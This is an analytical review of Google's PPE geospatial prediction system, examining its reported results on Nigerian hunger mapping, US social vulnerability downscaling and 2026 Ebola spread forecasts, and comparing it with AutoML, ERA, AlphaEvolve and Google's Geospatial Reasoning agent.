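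This is sensible, because five interviews are weak evidence. But it also makes an unusually hungry LGA with few interviews look more ordinary than it is, so missing such places will barely lower a model's test score. Ma and colleagues don't report how many households WFP interviewed per LGA, which household characteristics they used, or how uncertain the local estimates are. If the estimation model used inputs similar to PPE's, such as how urban a place is, the two models' estimates would tend to match even where both were wrong.

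They did keep the local estimates hidden from PPE during training, so it couldn't simply copy them.

### What the 66.1% measures

The table gives R² for each set of inputs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Inputs | R² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Month and year (the baseline) | 31.5% | 19.0–39.3% |
| Month, year and night lights | 49.8% | 39.8–57.9% |
| Month, year and vegetation | 60.1% | 40.3–72.8% |
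| PPE's full system | 66.1% | 55.9–72.8% |

The baseline is very weak. Ma and colleagues label it "Macro-Covariates + Interpolation", but the only inputs they describe are sin(2π × month/12), cos(2π × month/12) and the number of years since 2022. The sine and cosine place the months on a circle, so that December is next to January. The model can learn that hunger rises before the harvest and has changed over the years, but it can't distinguish between states, so in any given month it makes the same prediction for Borno, in the conflict-hit north-east, as for Lagos. Almost any relevant information that differed between states would have improved it.

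The researchers say they measured these R² values against state-level data. The 66.1% figure therefore describes how well PPE predicted the average for a state it had not seen. Such predictions are useful, since PPE had no survey figures to train on for six states and the capital territory, or for seven other states. But this is spatial regression rather than downscaling. The paper's abstract and results table, and Pasumarthi and Shetty's blog post, all present the figure as the result of downscaling to LGAs.

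The paper's only score for LGAs is a mean absolute error of 10.0 percentage points, 26% lower than the baseline's 13.6. This improvement is similar in size to the doubling of accuracy, because raising R² from 31.5% to 66.1% reduces the typical error (the root mean squared error) by about 30%.

Even the local score doesn't show that PPE can identify the hungriest parts of a state. Suppose two LGAs in one state have rates of 20% and 30%, and two in another have 50% and 60%. Predicting 40% everywhere gives an average error of 15 points. Predicting each state's average, 25% and 55%, cuts the error to 5 points without distinguishing between LGAs in the same state. PPE's improvement over the baseline could likewise come mostly from distinguishing between states.

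Ma and colleagues could settle this by giving every LGA its state's predicted average and comparing the error with 10.0, or by reporting how well PPE ranks the LGAs within each state. The published maps don't help because they show state survey figures next to PPE's LGA predictions, without the local estimates.

### Which data produced the improvement

The model PPE selected for Nigeria relied on the date, night lights and vegetation. Food prices, news and deaths in conflict were also candidate inputs, but PPE did better without them. Pasumarthi and Shetty nevertheless attribute the Nigerian result to "localized market shocks, food price anomalies, and microclimate indicators". In their discussion, Ma and colleagues similarly credit food prices and the tone of news reports, though neither is in the model.

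Two of the model's four vegetation measures show how green an area is in a given month, one from Sentinel-2 and Landsat images and the other from NASA's MODIS instrument. The third is the long-term MODIS average for that calendar month, and the fourth is the current MODIS value divided by that average. If the MODIS value is usually 0.50 in August and is 0.45 this year, the fourth measure is 0.9.

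Ma and colleagues say these inputs capture drought and other shocks to farming. The inputs may also work simply because Nigeria's north is dry, its south is green, and hunger differs between them. The researchers don't report a score for the long-term average alone, which would show how much of the improvement comes from this permanent difference.

Drought alone doesn't explain other evidence on vegetation and hunger. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (Kopp, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) used WFP data on Nigeria from October 2022 to December 2023. Greener states had less hunger, but states that were greener than usual had more hunger, after allowing for the other inputs in the model.

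The lack of conflict data in PPE's chosen model is a concern because conflict is a major cause of hunger in Nigeria. WFP's *Conflict and funding cuts push northern Nigeria hunger to near-decade high* (2026), published in July, reports that more than 17 million people across nine northern states face crisis-level hunger or worse, almost two million more than previously projected. FEWS NET (2025), a famine early-warning service, expected attacks to disrupt farming in Benue, Niger and Plateau states. Satellite data may show a town's lights going out when its people flee, but it could miss the theft of a village's harvest.

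Still, conflict data might not have improved the state-level score. Kopp and colleagues included battles and deaths in their model and found no clear association with hunger after accounting for location, time and the other inputs. Averages for whole states may be too coarse to show the effect of an attack on a few villages.

### From US counties to ZIP codes

In the American test, PPE learned from about 3,000 counties and predicted the Social Vulnerability Index for about 33,000 ZIP Code Tabulation Areas, the Census Bureau's approximations of postal ZIP codes. (Ma and colleagues say in one passage that the test used census tracts, but their results and list of benchmarks both give ZIP areas.) The local scores here come from the CDC's published index, so the researchers didn't have to estimate them.

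| Inputs | Mean R² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Map coordinates and state (the baseline) | 11.0% | 10.0–12.3% |
| Covariates | 25.6% | 24.3–26.9% |
| PDFM | 36.9% | 36.0–37.9% |
| Covariates and PDFM | 37.6% | 36.7–38.6% |

PDFM alone performs almost as well as PDFM combined with the covariates, which raise R² by only 0.7 points, and the intervals overlap. Ma and colleagues nevertheless attribute the "major performance breakthrough" to combining the two.

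PDFM had an advantage in this test because Google trained it on counties and postal codes linked in one network, so a relation learned from county embeddings is more likely to hold for postal code embeddings. It might not do as well in a country where it covers only one level of government.

An R² of 37.6% is still low. Since the index is a percentile rank, that R² corresponds to a typical error of about 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for the baseline. When PPE trained on some counties and predicted the same index for others, its R² was 66.2%.

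Some of that drop comes from how the CDC calculates the index. According to CDC/ATSDR's *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the CDC ranks counties against other counties and ZIP areas against other ZIP areas. A poverty rate of 25% might put a county in the 90th percentile but a ZIP area only in the 80th, because poverty rates vary more among ZIP areas. A model that had learned the county scale perfectly would then be 10 points off for that ZIP area.

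Ma and colleagues report in their discussion that adding AlphaEarth to the covariates and PDFM made the predictions worse, lowering R² from 52.0% to 40.1%. They suggest that detailed satellite data introduce noise or accidental correlations when a model moves to smaller areas. This is plausible because a ZIP area can, for instance, be entirely forest or entirely city, while most counties are a mixture, so the model has to extrapolate from mixtures it has seen to extremes it hasn't.

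But neither of those figures appears in the results table, where the covariates and PDFM together score 37.6%. Even the lower figure, 40.1%, is higher than the best score in the table. The figures may come from an earlier version of the test or from only part of the index. The size of AlphaEarth's effect is unknown until the researchers explain the difference.

PPE is also supposed to recognize from the user's wording when a task involves downscaling. But the prompt printed for this test asks for "a spatial regression model" and doesn't mention counties or ZIP codes, so PPE must have got those details elsewhere, perhaps from the data files.

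The test is useful for research, but it doesn't fill a gap in the available data, because CDC/ATSDR have published the index for ZIP areas since the 2022 edition. Ma and colleagues, however, describe it as typically available only for counties.

### How other researchers estimate hunger in Nigeria

Kopp and colleagues worked on a closely related problem, predicting the share of households with insufficient food in states that WFP didn't survey. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby places and times have similar values. Their model for the rate p in a given state and week is

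log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + xβ + f(place, week) + u + error

The term xβ is a weighted sum of covariates such as vegetation, inflation and conflict. The term f captures patterns in space and time, and u lets each state differ from its neighbours. In the spatial part of f, the correlation between two states is exp(−d/ρ), where d is the distance between them and the model estimates ρ from the data. If ρ were 200 kilometres, states 200 kilometres apart would have a correlation of 0.37, and states 600 kilometres apart would have a correlation of 0.05.

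The researchers divided the 25 surveyed states into five groups and tested each model on states outside its training data. The table gives the results in percentage points. Coverage is the share of survey values that fell inside the model's 95% intervals, so it should be close to 95%.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with covariates | 4.2 | 99.4% | 33.9 |
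| Bayesian ridge regression | 4.5 | 70.3% | 11.2 |
| XGBoost | 5.0 | 25.2% | 3.7 |
| Neural network | 5.6 | 74.5% | 17.9 |
| Gaussian process without covariates | 6.9 | 100% | 47.6 |

These errors are for states and cover a shorter period, so they can't be compared with PPE's 10.0. Local rates are harder to predict. Ma and colleagues give no mean error for states, and Kopp and colleagues give no R², so the two studies have no score in common either.

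The results suggest that PPE chose the right sort of inputs. The Gaussian process without covariates, which used only location and time, had the largest error. In Chad, however, covariates made almost no difference. The error was 4.6 points without them and 4.7 with them. PPE's only hunger test was in Nigeria, and a method that works there may therefore add little in a neighbouring country.

The intervals matter even more to anyone acting on the predictions. The 95% intervals from XGBoost, which WFP uses for its own estimates, contained the survey value only a quarter of the time. The Gaussian process's intervals were much more reliable, but they were 34 percentage points wide on average. Even for a whole state, an estimate of 35% might come with a range of roughly 18% to 52%. Ma and colleagues report intervals for PPE's R² but none for its predictions in individual LGAs.

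Testing PPE in more countries would require comparable data from each. *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset* (2025) was compiled for this kind of predictive modelling and could be a starting point.

### What an aid agency could do with the map

The most reasonable use of PPE's map is deciding where to collect data next. Kopp and colleagues propose resuming surveys in a state when the upper end of its 95% interval stays above a danger threshold for a set period. An agency could use the map similarly, sending interviewers to LGAs that look worse than expected, but PPE would first need to provide intervals for those LGAs.

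The map could also give a rough picture of places with no recent figures. Where Ma and colleagues have estimated local rates from interviews, those estimates are probably the better guide, since PPE's error is measured against them. Nobody has checked PPE's predictions in the other 193 of the 774 LGAs, which may differ from the rest because WFP tends to skip states it considers stable. PPE may therefore be less accurate outside the surveyed states. Kopp and colleagues give the same warning about their own model.

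An agency shouldn't use the map alone to decide which LGAs get food. If the agency sends food to every LGA where more than 40% of households have too little to eat, then with an average error of 10 points, an LGA predicted to be at 35% could easily be at 45% and miss out.

A map of areas also can't show which households need help. Whether an LGA's rate is 30% or 60%, it has thousands of hungry families and many others that are eating adequately. When its funding fell in 2025, WFP checked its lists of recipients in Nigeria and concentrated on the most vulnerable households.

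A direct test of the local predictions would be affordable. WFP could pick 20 LGAs at random, including some in unsurveyed states, and interview 270 households in each. That would take 5,400 interviews, fewer than the 8,100 for one round across 30 states. WFP could then compare the measured rates with PPE's predictions, with each state's average and with the estimates that served as ground truth.

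## How well did it predict where Ebola would spread in 2026?

PPE's main Ebola result comes from five weekly forecasts of which health zones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo the virus would reach next. PPE listed ten zones each week, and its lists included 15 of the 18 zones that became infected. At its published rate, the baseline would have included about 13, and a difference of two zones could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues also seem to have made the forecasts after the five weeks were over, using data that may have been more complete than anyone had at the time.

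### The outbreak

The Bundibugyo virus is one of several that cause Ebola disease. People catch it through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who has the disease or has died of it. By late August 2026, no vaccine or specific treatment had been shown to work against it in patients, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists. Responders therefore depend on finding patients early, isolating them and tracing their contacts, and they have to decide where to look first.

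*Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) dates the earliest known symptoms to 24 April. INRB's laboratory found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples on 14 May, and the government declared an outbreak the next day. By 14 July, the day after PPE's last test week ended, Congo had 2,073 confirmed cases in 45 health zones, according to *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*. By 2 December, the total had reached 12,550 confirmed cases, including 6,209 deaths, in 69 zones, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

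Congo's health ministry organises care and counts cases in 519 areas called health zones. Predicting which zone the virus will reach next is hard, partly because case counts arrive late. A patient who falls ill on 1 June might give a sample on the 6th and enter the official count on the 10th. On 8 June, the count for the previous week still misses that patient and others like them, so a growing outbreak can look as if it is slowing down.

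The other difficulty is that people travel to some nearby places more than to others. *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026), by Flowminder, a foundation that specialises in mobile phone data, tracked phones seen between 3 and 23 April in the three zones where the outbreak began. By 24 May, 22% of them had been seen in the zone of Lita, and less than a hundredth as many in each of Adja and Adi, two other zones in the same province. A map of distances alone wouldn't show this difference, which depends on roads, markets, mines and family ties.

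### The model PPE had to beat

The baseline is a model by INRB and its partners. Onesime Mbulayi and Ciara Judge co-wrote both the PPE paper and the INRB article it cites for this model. Their involvement should have helped the team reproduce the model correctly, but it also means that no independent group ran the comparison.

The model starts with confirmed cases, arranged by the day each patient fell ill. If that date is missing, the model estimates it from the sample date and the usual delay between falling ill and being sampled. It then corrects for late reports. For example, if 60% of a week's cases are usually registered by the end of that week, 12 registered cases become an estimated 20.

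Next, the model weights the cases by generation time, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. A patient infected two weeks ago is more likely to be infecting others now than one infected yesterday or two months ago. The researchers tried three versions, with average generation times of 12.0, 15.3 and 18.0 days.

Finally, the model multiplies the weighted cases by a mobility matrix, a table of how much people travel between each pair of zones. The result is the importation pressure on each zone. In symbols, the pressure on zone i in week t is

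Pᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Σₛ g(s) Iⱼ(t − s)

where Iⱼ(t − s) is the estimated number of cases in zone j, s weeks earlier, g(s) is the generation-time weight, and Wᵢⱼ measures travel from j to i.

Suppose the weights for the last three weeks, starting with the most recent, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Zone A had 40, 30 and 20 cases in those weeks, so its weighted total is 8 + 15 + 6 = 29. Zone B had 10 cases every week, so its weighted total is 10. If zone X receives 1% of A's people and 8% of B's, the pressure on it is 0.29 + 0.80 = 1.09. If zone Y receives 2% of A's people and 1% of B's, the pressure on it is 0.58 + 0.10 = 0.68. X is at greater risk, although Y has the stronger link to the larger outbreak.

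The phone data cover only travel out of the three original zones, and Flowminder excluded 79 of the 519 destinations because of poor data. For all other pairs of zones, the INRB model estimates travel with formulas. A gravity model assumes more travel between places that are large and close together. A radiation model also counts the people living in between, since travellers may find what they need before going further. These formulas matter more as the virus spreads, because more of the travel that carries it starts in zones the phone data don't cover.

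The model also uses population, deprivation, economic output and the number of health facilities to estimate each zone's probability of infection. It then multiplies that probability by a vulnerability score, which is higher where health care is scarce, to get a priority score. Ma and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the baseline on its ranking of zones by probability or by priority. The two rankings can differ, since a zone with a 30% probability and a vulnerability of 0.4 has a priority of 0.12, while a zone with a 20% probability and a vulnerability of 0.9 has a priority of 0.18. A test of where the virus spreads should use probability, although priority is a sensible guide for sending help.

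### What the test found

PPE received the baseline's inputs and added its own, including population, road and building data, temperature, rainfall and PDFM embeddings. Ma and colleagues set the training cut-offs at 18 May, 25 May and 1 June, and had PPE forecast from 8, 15, 22 and 29 June and 6 July. Each forecast ranked the still-uninfected zones by their risk of a first case within seven days. The paper's benchmark summary lists seven training weeks instead of three, probably because PPE could also train on the earlier test weeks for its later forecasts.

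The model had few examples to learn from. If 45 zones had cases by mid-July and 18 of them were first infected during the test, only about 27 had been infected before the first forecast.

| Model | Recall@10 | 95% interval | Zones caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRB baseline | About 73% | Not reported | About 13, if tested on the same 18 |
| PPE without embeddings | 77.8% | 54.8–91.0% | 14 of 18 |
| Full PPE | 83.3% | 60.8–94.2% | 15 of 18 |

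The baseline's 73% is well inside both of PPE's intervals. Those intervals match the ones Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives for 18 independent trials. They are probably too narrow, because Ebola spreading to one zone affects the chance that it reaches neighbouring zones.

Comparing the two models zone by zone wouldn't make the result convincing. In the most favourable case, PPE caught every zone the baseline caught, plus two more. If the models were equally good and disagreed on two zones, PPE would be right on both one time in four.

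PPE also made many false alarms. Of the 50 picks in its five lists of ten, 15 were right, or 30%. A perfect forecast would have reached only 36%, because there were 18 zones to find. A reader who relied on the example prompt's faulty definition of Recall@10 would expect about eight correct picks a week, but PPE averaged three.

The list may still be useful, because checking the laboratories and clinics of ten zones each week is far easier than checking nearly 500, and a zone that isn't infected one week may be infected the next. But it is a poor basis for expensive or disruptive measures, such as restricting travel, since seven of its ten zones would typically have no new infection that week.

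### Where does the 73% come from?

Ma and colleagues give the baseline's score only as "~73" and don't list the zones or weeks. In one place they credit it to a web page by the Epidemiological.org Consortium, and in another they say they compared PPE with INRB's published predictions. Both may come from the same model, but Ma and colleagues don't explain how the two sources relate.

No whole number of zones out of 18 gives 73%, since 13 is 72.2% and 14 is 77.8%. The figure could be loosely rounded, or it could be an average of weekly scores, which can differ from the score for all the zones together. It could also come from other weeks or from a two-week forecast, which the INRB model also makes. Scores from different weeks aren't comparable because some weeks are harder to predict. Spread to a zone next to the epicentre, for example, is much easier to predict than a jump to a distant city.

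PPE spent its first session on this task reproducing the baseline, so the team probably already has the baseline's score on the same 18 zones. That score would show whether PPE leads by two zones, one or none.

Comparing the engine's predictions with a simpler method, such as ranking destinations by phone data, would also help. On 4 June, Flowminder reported that eight of the top ten destinations in its phone data had confirmed cases. The other two, Tchomia and Drodro, had cases by 25 June, according to Flowminder's *Supporting surveillance and response priorities for the 2026 DRC Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026). By then, 21 of the top 30 destinations in an updated ranking had cases, compared with six of the next 30.

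Many of those zones were infected before the test began, so these figures don't measure forecast accuracy. But they suggest a baseline that requires no modelling, which is listing each Monday the ten uninfected zones that rank highest for travel from the epicentre. Ma and colleagues don't report how many of the 18 zones such a list would have included. If it had included 14, most of PPE's success would come from phone data it was given at the start.

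### Was it a real-time forecast?

Ma and colleagues call the work "real-time" in their introduction and conclusion, but their appendix describes it as "simulating" the outbreak from May to July. They say they accessed INRB's case register on 1 August, almost three weeks after the last test week ended. The test therefore appears to be a hindcast, in which a model forecasts past weeks using only what was known before each one. Researchers often test forecasts this way, but the results are reliable only to the extent that later information is excluded.

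Such information can get in through revised case files, and the way the model dates cases makes the problem worse. Suppose a zone's first patient fell ill on 5 June and the laboratory confirmed the case on 12 June. An August file arranged by date of illness would show the zone as already infected on 8 June, so the test of a forecast made that day would leave it out. Responders on 8 June would have thought the zone was clear and would have wanted the forecast to flag it, so the test can omit some of the zones that mattered most.

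INRB's register is on GitHub, which keeps earlier versions of files. The team could have used the version available each Monday, but they don't say whether they did.

People also added the zones of Oicha, Makiso-Kisangani and Lubunga to the data by hand. Official situation reports listed confirmed cases there, but the patient register had none. If all three were among the 18, they made up a sixth of the test. Makiso-Kisangani probably was, since Flowminder listed it without a confirmed case on 25 June and was already tracking travel out of Kisangani in a July follow-up. Adding these zones was right because the test should include real infections, but each one needed the correct date. An entry dated too early would have removed the zone from the test or given the model early information about cases nearby.

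Later information could also have come from PDFM. Ma and colleagues don't say which month's version they used, and the search data in a July version could reflect how people reacted to Ebola in their area.

The choice of model may have raised the score too, as in the Nigerian test. The paper doesn't say which weeks PPE used to choose its inputs and settings for the headline result. If PPE used the five test weeks, an extra zone or two could be luck.

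In one respect, PPE had less information than a real forecaster would have had. The phone-data report that Ma and colleagues cite covers travel up to 24 May. Flowminder's report of 29 June, which came out in time for the 6 July forecast, covered travel up to 8 June and added three zones in Nord-Kivu province as starting points.

### Predicting new zones and predicting case numbers

Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of modelling the outbreak in the provinces of Ituri and Nord-Kivu. One, which they call spatial transmission regression, uses boosted trees to learn which features of a zone are associated with infection. The other is an SEIR model, which divides a population into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or dead.

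An SEIR model moves people between the groups in small steps. Suppose a zone has 30 exposed and 20 infectious people, and nearly everyone else is susceptible. If each infectious person infects 0.2 others per day, 4 more people become exposed by the next day. If a tenth of the exposed become infectious and a tenth of the infectious recover or die, 3 people enter the infectious group and 2 leave it. The zone then has 31 exposed and 21 infectious people. PPE's version also moves infection between zones and lets local conditions change the transmission rate.

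| Model | Inputs | Top-10 accuracy | Error in case numbers (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Baseline | 0.5 | 6.08 |
| Regression | With covariates | 0.8 | 4.29 |
| Regression | With PDFM embeddings | 0.7 | 5.22 |
| SEIR | Baseline | 0.3 | 7.22 |
| SEIR | With PDFM embeddings | 0.4 | 3.48 |
| SEIR | With learned covariates | 0.4 | 0.92 |

Regression was better at ranking zones, with a best score of 0.8 compared with 0.4 for SEIR, but SEIR was better at predicting case numbers. This makes sense, because an SEIR model describes how an outbreak grows once it is established, whereas a single traveller can carry the virus to a new zone. Ma and colleagues suggest using regression to predict which zones the virus will reach next and SEIR to decide how to share out resources. Stewart writes in *How We Track an Epidemic in Real Time* that public health teams need quick answers to questions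 such as how many hospital beds will be needed next week.

The error of 0.92 is surprisingly small. Confirmed cases rose from 782 on 13 June to 2,073 on 14 July, about 290 a week, and most were in a few zones. If the test covered 70 zones, being wrong by ten cases in just one would produce an error of 1.2 even if every other prediction were perfect. Ma and colleagues don't give the units or the exact test weeks, so the figure may be on a different scale. They also don't explain what the "learned covariates" are, although these cut the error by almost three-quarters.

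The results also conflict on whether embeddings help. In the headline test, recall rose from 14 zones to 15 when PPE added PDFM. In this comparison, adding PDFM to the regression lowered its accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7, which is also a one-zone difference if accuracy means the share of the ten picks that were right. Adding PDFM also made the predicted case numbers worse, though it improved the SEIR model.

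Even the gain from 14 to 15 may not have come from the embeddings. In the results table, 77.8% is the score for PPE without embeddings, but according to the paper's discussion, that score already includes them and the rest of the gain came from better selection of data and models. The evidence that the covariates helped is stronger, since they raised the regression's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8.

### What the case counts leave out

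All these scores rely on confirmed cases, so a zone counts as newly infected only once someone has detected the virus there. Lita had no confirmed cases in Flowminder's first report, on 28 May, despite receiving more travellers from the epicentre than anywhere else. Flowminder recommended checking how well surveillance worked there, and by 1 June Lita had a confirmed case. PPE's inputs include health facilities, so it could partly be learning where doctors are likely to detect Ebola. A zone with few clinics might then look safe in both the forecast and the confirmed cases, even if Ebola had spread there.

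Other groups' estimates suggest that many infections went unreported. *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), summarises several of them. Epiforecasts, a group that includes researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, estimated that there had been 3.0 to 10.2 infections for every confirmed case by 13 June. Imperial College London's earlier estimate, for 16 May, was 1.2 to 2.4 infections per confirmed case. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) presents the Imperial group's work with WHO and Congolese researchers, including Dav Ebengo of the PPE team.

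The share of infections that goes undetected varies between zones, which can distort the ranking. If the share were the same everywhere, counting the missed infections would raise all the pressures by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. But suppose one zone has 40 confirmed cases and another has 10. If half of infections are detected in the first and a tenth in the second, the first has 80 infections and the second has 100. A model working from confirmed cases would still treat the first as four times as dangerous. Flowminder warned of this problem in Nord-Kivu, where limited testing probably hid many cases.

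Phone data have a similar weakness, since they show how people in general travel, and sick people may travel differently. In *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026) estimated the size of the outbreak from cases that had reached Uganda. Most crossings of that border are short trips, but all the imported cases confirmed at the time were people who had come for treatment. Allowing for both facts changed the estimates substantially. Within Congo, a zone with a good hospital may likewise attract more infected people than its ordinary traffic suggests.

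### How other forecasts have done

Most other models of this outbreak estimated different things, so their scores can't be compared with PPE's 83.3%. The most similar is by Epistorm, a group led by Northeastern University in Boston. It combined air travel with local commuting, and on 22 May Epistorm used it to rank places in the region by their share of the risk of receiving a case. Bukavu, a city in eastern Congo, ranked fourth. Epistorm cited a case there as validation, but one case is weak evidence. ECDC also noted that the estimates needed adjusting as border controls and airport closures disrupted travel.

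The outbreak's size has been hard to forecast. CDC's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) considered several levels of isolation. According to ECDC's summary, it projected a 65% chance of more than 20,000 cases within three months if only 20% of infected people were isolated. ESCMID reports 5,514 confirmed cases by 22 August, near the end of that period. This count doesn't refute the projection, because the true share isolated is unknown and the total would reach 20,000 with only about 3.6 infections for each confirmed case. ECDC thought the model might overestimate cases, since it assumed rapid transmission and no change in people's behaviour.

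By contrast, the scenarios in the study that counted 2,073 cases by mid-July were too low. They ranged from about 2,435 to 10,839 cases for 14 January 2027, but the real total passed 10,839 more than a month before that date. One of the study's main growth curves had also predicted too few cases in each of four checks on earlier data.

Research on other diseases gives further reason for caution. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026) compared 11 forecasting methods that use geography with three that forecast each place separately, on 11 epidemic datasets. Using information about which places border each other generally didn't improve the forecasts, and the models often underestimated outbreaks or missed them. PPE may avoid some of these failures because it uses richer information than shared borders and because predicting first infections is a different task, but five weeks are too few to tell.

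### More outbreaks, and more of this one

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is "limited to a single outbreak" and that tests on other diseases, places and surveillance systems would strengthen their claims. There is some evidence on another disease for PDFM, but not for PPE. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* added a 200-number version of the embeddings to past surveillance data to predict where cholera would emerge in 403 Congolese health zones. It reports better forecasts four to eight weeks ahead, in a test that covered 89 weeks, compared with five for Ebola. However, cholera returns to many of the same places, so that model had 722 weeks of history to learn from, while a new Ebola outbreak has no comparable record.

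The 2026 outbreak could provide a larger test. Between 14 July and 2 December, the number of affected zones rose from 45 to 69. The 24 additional zones outnumber the 18 in the original test, and some are in provinces the virus had not reached by 14 July.

They may also be harder to predict. WHO's update of 26 August lists six zones that had reported their first cases since 14 August. None was among the top 30 destinations from the original epicentre in Flowminder's June ranking. Three (Mutwanga, Manguredjipa and Biena) were in the top 30 for travel out of the affected part of Nord-Kivu, and two (Ganga and Viadana) were not in the top 90 on either list. A model that relied on the phone data from May would probably have missed most of them.

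PPE's developers could run a true real-time test by publishing its ten zones every Monday, alongside INRB's ten and the ten highest-ranked zones in the latest phone data. They could then score all three lists a few weeks later, once late reports have come in.

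## How does it differ from other AI systems that build models or analyse the Earth?

PPE overlaps with several other kinds of AI system. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software also searches for the best model. Two other Google systems, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) and AlphaEvolve, write whole programs and improve them. Google's Geospatial Reasoning agent, Earth AI's question-answering agent, also takes plain-language requests about places. The systems differ mainly in what people have to supply and what the system chooses for itself.

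| System | What people supply | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML | A finished table and the column to predict | The kind of model and its settings |
| ERA and AlphaEvolve | A problem and a score to maximise | The program |
| Geospatial Reasoning agent | A question | Which existing data, models and tools to use, and in what order |
| PPE | A request and some known values of the target | The covariates, the embeddings, the kind of task, and the model |

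### Systems that start from a table or a score

AutoML starts at roughly the same point as PPE's last stage. A user of FLAML, one of the AutoML libraries that Ma and colleagues cite, might supply a table with one row per census tract and name the column to predict. The software tries different models and settings and returns the best one. It doesn't search for a missing column on median age, or check whether a column on cholesterol drugs reveals the value to be predicted. Any advantage PPE has over AutoML must therefore come mostly from its data. In the disaster test, PPE's model search did no better than boosted trees with fixed settings when it had only embeddings.

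ERA searches over programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how an LLM writes a program, the system scores it, and a tree search guides which version to revise next. The search can return to an earlier version when a series of changes stops helping.

ERA produced 14 models that beat the CDC's ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 hospitalisations. The ensemble combines forecasts from many expert teams, so it is a much more demanding baseline than most of PPE's. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) announced the system's publication in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, ERA's only geospatial task was dividing satellite and aerial images into categories such as road or water. That task comes with labelled images, so ERA didn't have to find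 any data.

AlphaEvolve also uses an LLM to write and improve programs. Google DeepMind's May post *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped optimise Earth AI's models and raised the accuracy of disaster-risk predictions by 5% across 20 categories, including wildfires, floods and tornadoes.

PPE's disaster test also has 20 targets, though Google DeepMind doesn't say whether they are the same ones. If they are, the 59.9% baseline was already out of date when Google announced PPE in August. AlphaEvolve's result would be about 62.9% if its 5% gain was relative, or 64.9%, exactly PPE's reported score, if the gain was 5 percentage points. The AlphaEvolve post thanks Shravya Shetty, a senior author of the PPE paper, so the two teams were in contact and a direct comparison should have been easy to arrange.

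Ma and colleagues say that ERA and AlphaEvolve need a well-defined objective, whereas PPE identifies the task and the objective itself. The six prompts they print barely test this, because all six specify a type of task or model and five specify the score to report. The prompt for the ZIP-area test specifies the wrong type of task. A real test would be a request such as "Where in Ohio should we send mobile clinics?", which would require PPE to work out what to predict and how to measure success.

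### Answering questions and making predictions

The Geospatial Reasoning agent mostly looks things up and calculates. One question in its evaluation asks which Nebraska county is farthest from the Carhenge landmark, and what the median age there was in 2019. Answering it requires fetching the county boundaries and Carhenge's coordinates, measuring the distances, and looking up the age in Data Commons. The answer is Richardson County, where the median age was 47.7 years. Nobody has to train a model for this because the Census Bureau has already published the figure, whereas PPE is for cases where the figure doesn't exist.

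The two systems also overlap. The agent can forecast time series and fit small models to embeddings, and Slonim and colleagues list PPE among its tools. In principle, a user could ask the agent a question and have it use PPE to make the prediction. The agent's benchmarks don't test its prediction tools, so the results don't measure PPE's accuracy.

Since October 2025, Google has grouped the agent's tools into "skills", each with written instructions, and made the agent write a plan before fetching any data. The LLM initially receives only the skills' names and short descriptions, then loads the full details of those it needs, because LLMs choose tools less accurately from a long list. Further instructions tell the agent to give up on a data request after more than three failed calls to the same tool, and to disclose any substitute data it uses.

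### What the agent's evaluation found

Slonim and colleagues compared four set-ups built on the same LLM. The first was the LLM alone. The second added web search, Google Maps, and a Python environment without internet access. The third had all the agent's skills and tools but no planning stage, and the fourth was the complete agent. They ran each set-up three times per question, with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer, cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four benchmarks:

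- **GeoExpertQueries** has 76 open-ended test problems, which Google keeps private. One of 25 similar problems that it has published asks how easily women in Sierra Leone can reach emergency obstetric care. For each problem, three experts independently wrote down how they would solve it. An LLM then graded how much of the expected analysis each system had carried out.
- **GeoKTools** has 220 test questions with calculated answers, like the one about Nebraska. They require between one and four types of tool.
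- **CBGB** has 44 questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as deforestation and wildfire damage. An answer must match the reference to two significant figures.
- **UnivEARTH**, in the version used here, has 140 yes/no questions based on NASA articles.

The table gives the scores out of 100 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Benchmark | LLM alone | With basic tools | With the agent's tools | Complete agent |
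|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoExpertQueries | 0.0 | 3.3 | 52.2 | 62.7 |
| GeoKTools | 40.5 | 40.0 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| CBGB | 12.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 | 86.4 |
| UnivEARTH | 93.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the tools. Planning helped only on the open-ended problems, and only with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without a plan, Flash often searched the web to answer a question about a flood or wildfire, without analysing any data. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, planning lowered the score from 50.8 to 47.6, possibly because that model followed its plan too rigidly. The complete agent cost about $0.20 per open-ended problem with Flash and $0.69 with Pro, not counting Earth Engine's computing.

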